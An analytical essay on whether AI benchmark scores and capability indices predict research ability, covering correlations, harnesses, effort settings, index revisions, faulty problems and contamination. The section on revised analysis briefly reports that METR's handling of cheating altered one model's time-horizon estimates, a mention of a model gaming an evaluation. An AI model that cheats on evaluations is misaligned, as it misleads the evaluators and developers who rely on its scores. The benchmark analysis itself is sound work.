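Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of the combinations of scores on which models differ most. Two combinations accounted for most of the variation. The first was roughly general ability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because models high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often were.

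The first factor may also look more important than it is, because the data span several years. Suppose two skills both improve over time but are uncorrelated among models of the same age. If progress over time causes 90% of the variation in each skill, their correlation across all the models will be 0.9. Epoch AI similarly warns that models released years apart rank in nearly the same order on almost any benchmark. A developer choosing between two models released in the same month needs the correlation among models of that age, which may be much lower than 0.73.

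Model size can have the same effect as time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares three ways of explaining results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

The first method was a latent factor model, which psychologists use for people and in which a few hidden abilities produce the scores. Its dominant factor appeared to largely reflect the number of parameters in the AI model. The second, an observational scaling law, compresses the scores into a few components and uses them to predict performance on other tasks. Its main component also followed size. In Kearns' own version, size affects the abilities, and the abilities affect the scores, with some measurement error. On measures that penalise complexity, this version fitted the data better than the first, and it no longer had the dominant factor. It also predicted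 results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the second.

A strong general factor therefore doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability. Larger models may be better at both arithmetic and grammar without either skill helping the other. This doesn't matter much to a buyer who only wants to know which model is better at most things. But if a developer improves a model by training it on mathematics while keeping its size the same, its other skills may improve much less than we would expect from the old correlations. Kearns studied open models on short language tasks, though, so the result may not apply to the largest commercial models or to agents.

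### Finding the questions that still separate models

Ho and colleagues used average scores because results on individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks. Where they are available, item response theory can give every question its own difficulty and slope, and the same formula gives the probability *p* that a model answers it correctly. Statisticians measure how much one question helps to locate a model's ability by its information:

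information = α<sup>2</sup> × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A question provides the most information when *p* is 50% and almost none when the model is nearly certain to succeed or fail. Suppose a test has 100 questions with equal slopes. A strong model has a 98% chance on 60 of them, a 50% chance on 30, and a 2% chance on the other 10. The 30 middle questions provide about 85% of the information. If a new model has an 80% chance on those 30 and does no better on the rest, its expected total rises only from 74 to 83, although it has improved greatly on the questions that still separate models.

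The slopes can also reveal faulty questions. If strong models get a question wrong as often as weak ones do, its slope is close to zero, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the research institute RAND applied item response theory to tests of biological knowledge and skills that could be misused. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but some still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. Averaging all the tasks would have diluted those gains, as in the example.

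Artificial Analysis uses a simpler version of this idea for CritPt. It dropped 30 of the 70 problems because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 10 of the other 40 scores 57% on the full set but 25% on the hard subset.

However, these methods only find the questions that best rank models on the ability most of the questions share, and such questions can have nothing to do with research. A more serious problem for anyone who hopes to measure research ability with the ECI is that a good research test could have little influence on the index. Epoch AI estimates a noise level for each benchmark, and a benchmark whose results don't follow the common ability will have a high noise level and so count for little. If research ability is partly separate from what other tests measure, the index would treat much of what a good research test measured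 as noise.

### How much of each index involves research

Research tasks make up more of the Artificial Analysis index than of the ECI. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from real practice in the life, physical, mathematical, engineering and earth sciences, but AI research isn't one of its fields. A task counts as solved only if the result passes every automatic check. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes some model training, alongside software engineering, system administration, data processing and security. Together, the two tests make up 25% of the index, but AI R&D accounts for only part of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 10%.

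The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used didn't include RE-Bench, MLE-bench or PaperBench. The closest was WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. They also included DeepResearch Bench, but used its score for citation accuracy. The benchmarks that Epoch AI now runs itself mainly cover mathematics, science questions, factual questions, puzzles, games and programming. Programming is part of AI R&D, so a higher ECI is some evidence that a model is better at research engineering. It is much weaker evidence that the model is better at choosing research questions or interpreting results.

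Either index can therefore rise while research ability stays the same. If half the evidence about a model comes from mathematics tests, and all the tests are equally informative, a 10-point improvement in mathematics alone raises its ECI by about 5 points. In the Artificial Analysis index, 5% of the total depends on how rarely a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one. A model that improved from 50% to 90% on this measure by learning to say when it doesn't know an answer would gain 2 points without any new knowledge. Scores can rise even when the model hasn't changed. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a slight increase after it upgraded the models that grade the answers.

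A real improvement in AI research ability, on the other hand, might barely change the index. Suppose a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 involved training models, and an agent's success rate on them doubled from 30% to 60%. Its index would rise by 1 point, as it would after a 10-point gain on HLE-Diamond.

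## Whether higher test scores predict better research

When a new model beats an old one on a test or an index, a reader might conclude that the new model is also the better researcher, that its research ability has risen about as much as its score, or that any model with that score can do research. Each conclusion needs different evidence. A developer choosing between two agents only needs the ranking to be right. A forecaster extending a trend line needs research ability to rise in proportion to the score. A company with a safety threshold needs to know what a model can do at a given score.

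A test can rank models correctly but misstate how capable they are. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly ranked first on ARC-AGI-3, but its score of only 0.50% understated its ability.

### Skills that improve together over time

Newer models usually beat older ones on both reasoning tests and research tasks, so progress over time can inflate the correlation between the two, as it can among the benchmarks in an index. To see by how much, imagine that each model's abilities are

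reasoning = *T* + *A*

research = *T* + *B*

Here *T* is how far the whole field had progressed when the model came out. *A* and *B* are the model's own strengths, which have a variance of 1 and are independent of *T* and of each other. Only *T* connects the two abilities, so their correlation is

var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + 1)

Among models released over several years, *T* varies a lot. If its variance is 9, the correlation is 9/10, or 0.9. Among models released within a few months of each other, *T* hardly varies. If its variance is 0.25, the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The correlation differs only because the two calculations compare different sets of models.

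For a developer choosing between two new models, the relevant correlation is 0.2. If the abilities follow a bell curve, the model that reasons better is also the better researcher in 56% of pairs at that correlation, compared with 86% at a correlation of 0.9.

To find out which figure is closer to the truth for real models, evaluators would need reasoning-test and research-task results from many models released at about the same time, all run in the same harness with the same budget. About 30 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 would require about 190. Evaluators could get that many models by pooling several years of results and comparing each model only with others released around the same time. They could also train a copy of a model on reasoning problems alone, then test both the copy and the original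 on the same research tasks. A consistent difference would show that training in reasoning changes research ability.

### A prediction study with controls

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) did a study of this kind on common sense instead of research. They ran 23 open-weight models from six families on four well-known commonsense tests, such as choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The models also did eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a person with mistaken beliefs thinks.

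The commonsense tests mainly predicted performance on two of the eight tasks. One was about false beliefs, and the other, called TRIP, involved keeping track of physical changes in a story. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and results on three tests of other abilities, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. With so few models, though, the study could have missed real links.

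Controlling for general ability makes sense when testing whether a commonsense test measures common sense in particular. It is too strict if the goal is only to pick the best model, because a test of general ability could do that too. But even without the controls, the commonsense tests were often poor at picking models. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense test differed by six places from its rank on one of the other tasks, and only about one model was in the top three on both.

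The commonsense tests did better when Gevers and Daelemans predicted results for a model family they had left out. For false beliefs and TRIP, predictions that used the commonsense scores explained 48% and 45% of the variation in accuracy, far more than predictions from size and the other tests alone. For sarcasm, the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Repairing the tests didn't help either. A paraphrased version of one test correlated at 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original.

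The commonsense tests correlated no better with tasks that were supposed to involve the same kind of common sense than with tasks that weren't, which shows that a test's name is poor evidence of what it predicts. The tasks were short and multiple-choice, and the models were fairly small, so the results may not apply to research agents.

### Rankings among models of similar age

AstaBench has more than 2,400 problems in four categories: understanding scientific literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and end-to-end discovery, in which an agent has to complete a whole research project. *AstaBench update* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives results from April for six recent models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 58.0%, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.9%.

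Yet GPT-5.5 beat every Claude model in three of the four categories: coding, data analysis and reading. It finished 5.1 points behind Opus 4.7 overall, so if the categories count equally, it must have been more than 20 points behind in the fourth, end-to-end discovery. A developer who picked an agent by the first three scores would have chosen the weaker one for whole projects. However, a Claude model grades the end-to-end category and may favour agents built on Claude.

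The figures OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6 Astra allow a similar comparison. Of the four tests below, Terminal-Bench-Science is the closest to research.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (corrected set) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
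| Terminal-Bench-Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 21.4% | 52.6% |

The four models form six pairs. The index ranks three of them in the same order as Terminal-Bench-Science, as we would expect by chance. GPQA Diamond ranks five in the same order, even though its questions look much less like research. Four models are too few to conclude that GPQA is the better predictor, especially as the gaps between their GPQA scores are only one to three points.

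The only comparison here that involves AI research itself also gives mixed results. In Prime Intellect's long runs on the NanoGPT contest, Fable 5 did better than Opus 5, and Opus 5 did better than Sol. GPQA Diamond ranks the three in the reverse order, with two points between first and last. The Artificial Analysis index agrees with the NanoGPT runs on two of the three pairs.

### Whether gains are in proportion

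Astra leads Sol by 0.3 points on the index, 1.4 on GPQA Diamond, 14.6 on Tier 4 and 42.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science. The gap between the same two models can therefore look negligible or enormous depending on the test, partly because a model that scores 94.6% can gain only 5.4 more points.

Odds, the number of successes for each failure, allow for this. The odds rose roughly eightfold on Tier 4, from 4.9 to about 41, and roughly sixfold on Terminal-Bench-Science, from 0.29 to 1.8. By this measure, the gains in mathematics and scientific work were similar. The two Claude models don't fit the pattern, since Fable 5.1 has the same Tier 4 score as Fable 5 but more than twice its score on Terminal-Bench-Science.

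Research results may also rise out of proportion to test scores, because finishing a project requires getting many steps right. When AstaBench came out in August 2025, the best agent completed only 3% of its hardest end-to-end tasks perfectly, although it often got 60–70% of the required steps right. If a task has ten steps and an agent has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right 2.8% of the time. At 90% per step, it will do so 35% of the time. A 20-point gain on a test of single steps would then correspond to about twelve times as many finished projects.

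Steps in real research aren't independent, and a researcher can go back and fix a mistake. Still, by the same arithmetic, low scores on whole projects can rise quickly once an agent becomes fairly reliable at each part. AstaBench scores show some movement of this kind. Ai2 reports that the top scores rose substantially in coding and end-to-end discovery, but only moderately in data analysis and literature. Opus 4.7 scored 10.2 points higher than Opus 4.6 in end-to-end discovery and slightly lower in coding. It also took 54% more steps and cost 65% more on the end-to-end projects, so part of the gain may come from doing more work rather than better work.

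### High scores on solved problems, low scores on open ones

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (December 2025) introduced FrontierScience, a two-part test in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part.

The Olympiad part of *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 questions written by former medallists and coaches of international science competitions. Each has a short answer, usually a number or a formula. The Research part has 60 tasks written by working scientists, each designed to take a researcher at least three to five hours. One task is to explain how replacing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule changes its behaviour. GPT-5 grades these answers against a ten-point rubric, and an answer needs at least seven points to pass.

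These percentages don't show that GPT-5.2 was three times as good at Olympiad questions as at research, because a research task counts only if the answer reaches a pass mark. A model that earned 6.5 points on every research task would score 0%, and one that earned 7 on every task would score 100%. The test's makers also removed or revised questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, so both scores depend partly on how strict that screening was.

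GPT-5.2 led the Olympiad part, but the older GPT-5 tied with it on the Research part, at 25%. With 60 tasks, each Research score has a standard error of almost six points, so GPT-5.2 could still be better than GPT-5 at these tasks. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists a newer result, 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark. If Meta used the same 60 tasks, Muse Spark passed 23, compared with 15 for GPT-5.2. Muse Spark is the only model on that list, so it can't yet be used to rank newer models.

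Even the Research part of FrontierScience consists of self-contained tasks whose writers already know a good answer. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't assess whether models can come up with genuinely new hypotheses. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested models on problems that nobody had solved. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about the problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

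Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and Sol, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on Tier 4, whose problems have known answers, and still fail to resolve 97% of these conjectures.

Astra's two successes are unlikely to be luck. Adamczewski and Bloom repeated the attempts with different budgets and set-ups, and Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other models' failures on these two problems are therefore good evidence that Astra was better at them. Tier 4 ranks Astra first, while the Artificial Analysis index ranks both Claude models above Astra, so Tier 4 was the better guide to performance on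 these problems.

Astra resolved five of the conjectures across all its attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total. One was Erdős's problem number 1, from 1931, which concerns how small the largest number in a set can be if no two selections from the set have the same sum. Astra showed that the largest number can be smaller than Erdős had conjectured.

Astra may still be able to do research in mathematics despite scoring only 3%. Many experts had failed to solve these problems, and $300 would pay for very few hours of an expert's time. Lean also makes the task harder. An earlier OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Including failed attempts, the benchmark run cost about $10,000 per conjecture resolved, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for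 an important open problem.

### The case that better scores do mean better research

Over longer periods, models' rankings on reasoning tests largely match their rankings on research tasks. Models that score higher than those from a year earlier have also been better at post-training small models, at the NanoGPT contest and at the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate. The shadow evaluations cover only two models, which is too few to confirm or contradict this pattern.

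In mathematics, newer models have gone much further than Astra's two conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including Astra's five. OpenAI published many of the solutions in a large release that month. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

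That release, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, consists of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

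Mathematicians have verified only part of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of the three and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says he expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

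Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 4,000 problems were mostly hard or mostly easy. He says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that claims that a single agent solved a problem at the first attempt should be treated as unverified until others can run the model.

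Even with these reservations, the release is strong evidence that a model can produce large amounts of new mathematics, but weaker evidence that test scores predict this ability. OpenAI widened its evaluations because its existing mathematics tests had saturated, so those tests can't show how far the unreleased model is ahead of Astra.

### Whether mathematics is a guide to AI research

An agent that can work on an open conjecture for days, drop approaches that fail and finish with a correct proof has some of the persistence and judgement that AI research requires. Its results can also help AI developers directly. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the best possible method for multiplying large matrices has an exponent of exactly 2.25, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Doubling the size of two very large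 matrices would then multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the textbook method. Training a model consists largely of matrix multiplications, but whether the method saves money depends on how well engineers can make it run on real hardware.

But mathematics has proof checkers, and most AI research has no equivalent. A checker can pick out any correct proof from an agent's hundred attempts with almost no compute. If the agent writes a hundred reports on how to train a better model, somebody has to test them, and a test on a large model can take far more compute than writing the report did.

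The quality of research also depends on the choice of question. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what an important lemma should state is often much harder than proving it. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's unreleased model came up with some of its own problems, because those problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can do part of the work that benchmarks leave out, though it would still be unclear whether it can tell which questions are worth asking.

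People can also dispute what a checked proof proves. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A Cambridge team found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI later announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, is mathematically sound. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the official problem statement explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved.

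In these cases the checker worked correctly, but people still had to decide whether the theorem was the one they wanted. AI researchers make similar decisions in most projects, usually without a checker for the rest of the work. Sol and Fable 5 scored 83.0% and 87.8% on Tier 4, yet neither found anything comparable to the hidden training method in Epoch AI's test. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence about the parts of AI research where results can be checked easily and reliably, such as designing faster algorithms, than about choosing and interpreting experiments.

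### Training towards tests

Forecasters still have a good reason to use capability indices, because they usually compare models that are years apart. For those comparisons, the correlation in the invented example is 0.9, not 0.2. Ho and colleagues' combined ability scores predicted METR's time horizons well. But a correlation found in past models helps forecasters only if the same causes keep raising both test scores and research ability.

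That can stop being true when developers train towards the tests. Imagine that for several years every 10-point gain on a reasoning test has come with a 5-point gain on research tasks. A developer then trains its next model on similar puzzles, and the model's reasoning score rises by 20 points. A forecaster using the old pattern would expect a 10-point gain on research tasks, but the real gain might be 1 or 2 points if the model has mostly learned the format of the puzzles. Rankings also become less reliable, because some developers train towards the tests more than others. In the earlier example, if this training adds an unrelated variance of 1 to the reasoning scores, the correlation among models of similar age falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

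Models can be trained on research benchmarks too. Ai2 reports that a company called General Reasoning has turned one AstaBench task into a reinforcement learning environment, where a model practises the task and is rewarded for success. This practice could make the model better at research in general, but a higher score on that task would no longer be independent evidence of that improvement. Evaluators would have to look for gains on different kinds of research tasks that the model hadn't practised.

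Another safeguard is to use questions that models are unlikely to have seen. FrontierScience holds back several hundred questions to detect models that have seen the published ones. OpenAI used recent software flaws to check Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. On the original version, where models might have seen the flaws in training, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. On a version built from flaws of June to August 2026, OpenAI reports 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. The recent flaws may simply be harder to exploit. Either way, the original test ranked the two models correctly, but its scores very poorly predicted how often either would succeed with a flaw it hadn't seen.

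## Comparing models when tests, settings and scales change

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one version of ExploitBench and 39% on the other, so comparing it with another model requires knowing which version each was run on. Evaluators also keep replacing problems, graders and harnesses, and a model's score depends on how much it is allowed to spend. Two published scores often can't be compared without checking all of these.

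### Two scores for one model on one day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from the harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets too long, replace earlier material with a summary (compaction).

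The two figures also come from different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before acting. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings in each harness.

| Effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
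| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter adds at least 36 points at every effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra at "none" in the adapter beats Astra at "max" in the Standard harness by 34 points. Effort hardly matters in the adapter, where every score is close to 100%. In the Standard harness, scores vary a lot with effort but don't rise steadily, since "low" scores half as much as "none". The highest setting is also the cheapest there, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

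ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between companies. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The comparison that spread after the launch, which TNW admits it also printed, was 99.9% to 7.8%. Astra is far ahead either way, but mixing harnesses adds about 37 points to its lead.

### The case for a company's own harness

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth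 as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and Codex use both settings, so a test without them doesn't measure the products people use. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. They also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it had, the official harness put Sol at a disadvantage, and the comparison was unfair even though every model was tested with the same software.

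I think OpenAI is right for someone who wants to know what an agent can do for them. 

A developer that gives an agent research work will use the best harness it can get. A company checking its model against a safety threshold would underestimate the model by testing it without its usual memory. Comparing two models apart from the software around them requires testing both in the same harness.

A company's own harness can also hide differences between models. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in their harness, compared with 30.16% in the official one. The result is self-reported, and if it came from the public games, it isn't comparable with the official score, which comes from private games. Astra leads Opus 5 by 32 points in the Standard harness, but if the result holds up, that lead disappears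 when each model uses a harness that suits it.

One compromise is to score the model and harness together and label the result as a combined score. The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis (2026) does this, giving 62 to Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 54 to Muse Spark 1.3 in Meta's Muse Code. A buyer can use these scores directly, but can't tell from them how much of the eight-point gap would remain if the two models swapped harnesses.

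### Nine versions of one index

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its Intelligence Index between January and November 2026, according to its published version history. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in* reported that the January version replaced three older tests with harder ones and that the top score fell from 73 to 50. The drop came from the change in tests, since no model had become worse.

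Small updates to a test also change scores. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave Opus 5 a score of 61 on 24 July. Two weeks later, after upgrading the models that grade the answers, Artificial Analysis gave it 63. Fable 5 and Sol also rose by about two points, so the order didn't change.

The September versions did change the order. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, which had saturated, and added two tests of professional work. Version 4.3 brought in a harder version of Terminal-Bench and an office automation test. The table compares scores on version 4.1.1, from August, with those Artificial Analysis gave for version 4.3.

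| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

Astra rose from fifth of the six models to joint first. Its lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, partly because it scored 56% to Sol's 37% on the new Terminal-Bench in the Coding Agent Index.

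Subtracting the average fall of about 12 points from a model's old score gives its new score to within about two points for five of the models. For Astra it gives 49, but the real score is 53. The error is larger for Astra because the new tests suit it better than the old ones did, which nobody could have known from its old total.

Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had held back updates to keep its index stable during recent launches, but then decided that the frontier was moving too fast to wait. Without updates, the index would have kept GPQA Diamond, which could no longer separate the best models.

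### Errors in the problems

Evaluators sometimes have to change a test because it contains errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. GPT-5.2's December 2025 score of 40.3% on the lower tiers came from the old version, so it is not comparable with a newer model's score on the corrected one.

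Some conclusions still hold after the correction. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 when the tier was released in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. If 42% of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the 2025 model would have solved about 9% of the valid ones, so the faulty problems can account for very little of the increase.

Errors in a benchmark matter much more when scores are high. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding problems, and in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote a correct fix every time but failed those 82 problems would score about 84%. Two models scoring 80% and 84% might differ mainly in how often their fixes happened to pass faulty tests.

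The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix, so a higher score at the top of the scale may reflect better memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

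Problem dates can help detect contamination. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) cites a check by Narayanan and Kapoor of GPT-4 on Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added after that date. A single average over old and new problems would have hidden this difference.

### Revised analysis

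A model's score can change even when the problems and its answers stay the same. In March 2026, METR corrected the statistical model it uses to estimate time horizons, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. If METR had measured one model at five hours in January and a newer one at four and a half hours in April, the newer model would look worse, even though the older one's corrected horizon might be only four hours.

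The correction matters less for the long-term trend. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20% cut sets the trend back by about five weeks. The way METR treats cheating can matter far more, as GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons showed.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index change routinely because Epoch AI estimates all the models and benchmarks together. A new result for one model can slightly change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore other models' scores. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another. Epoch AI also warns that it may revisit the two models that fix the scale. A difference of less than a point between editions is therefore not evidence of progress, and anyone calculating a rate of improvement should take every score from the same edition.

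### Paying for a higher score

On version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, and the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). It led the index with 58, so at its lowest setting it scores about 35, one point less than Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. The gap between settings also varies with the index version. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 20 points on version 4.3 and 29 on version 5.0.

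The newest scores come from version 5.0.1. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that, at their highest settings, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and GPT-6.2 Sol 57. The older GPT-6 Astra also scored about 57.

GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 per task. At the highest settings, it is about level with Opus 5.5, scoring 57 to Opus 5.5's 58. At about a dollar per task, GPT-6.2 Sol leads 57 to 35. The scores come from versions 5.0 and 5.0.1, which differ only in how they grade one test. That test has a weight of 10%, so the grading change can't explain a 22-point gap. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the user is willing to pay ten dollars a task.

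A graph of score against cost shows both answers at once. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a curve for each model by connecting its results at different reasoning levels, and the curves typically flatten as the model thinks for longer. If one model scores at least as high as another and costs less, a buyer can choose it without deciding how much a point is worth. GPT-6.2 Sol has this advantage over the older GPT-6 Astra, which scores about the same but costs more, at $6.24 per task.

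Costs can also be misleading, because they depend on token prices. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4.00 per task on the index, 36% less than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had cut its main token prices by 20%, which alone would have brought the cost down to $4.99. The rest of the saving came from a bigger discount on repeated input and possibly from using fewer tokens. To judge whether a model has become more efficient, a researcher should also check how many tokens it uses.

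The saving also varies with the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scores nine points higher than the old one on Terminal-Bench-Science at less than a third of the cost, a much larger saving than on the index.

### Linking an old scale to a new one

The most reliable way to compare an old model with a new one is to run both on the same version of a test. Artificial Analysis did something similar in November, when it corrected the grading of CritPt and regraded every model. Regrading is cheap if the evaluator has kept the answers. Running a model on a new test costs more, and a single ARC-AGI-3 run with Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Companies also withdraw old models. A model from 2023 might also score close to zero on every test in the current index, which would show little about how far behind it was.

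Designers of school exams compare results across different tests by repeating some questions. Suppose model P scored 70% on an old test and model Q scored 55% on a harder new one, and the two tests share 40 questions. If P solved 50% of the shared questions and Q solved 65%, Q is probably the better model despite its lower overall score.

This works badly if the shared problems have leaked. Q is newer, so it may have trained on them, in which case its 65% would reflect memory. The blogger datamager notes that the SAT, the American college entrance test, uses repeated questions to link its scores over the years, and argues that leaks rule this out for AI. The blogger's own index uses old models as the fixed points, with o1 set at 1,200, because a finished model doesn't change. But the harness around it can change, and o1 might do much better in a 2026 harness than it did in 2024.

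In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a second index, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. ITHome reports that it covers major language models released since November 2022 and is based partly on Epoch AI's method. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability. Like Epoch AI's index, it assigns each model a single ability value, which can't explain a change like GPT-6 Astra's unusual gain between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3.

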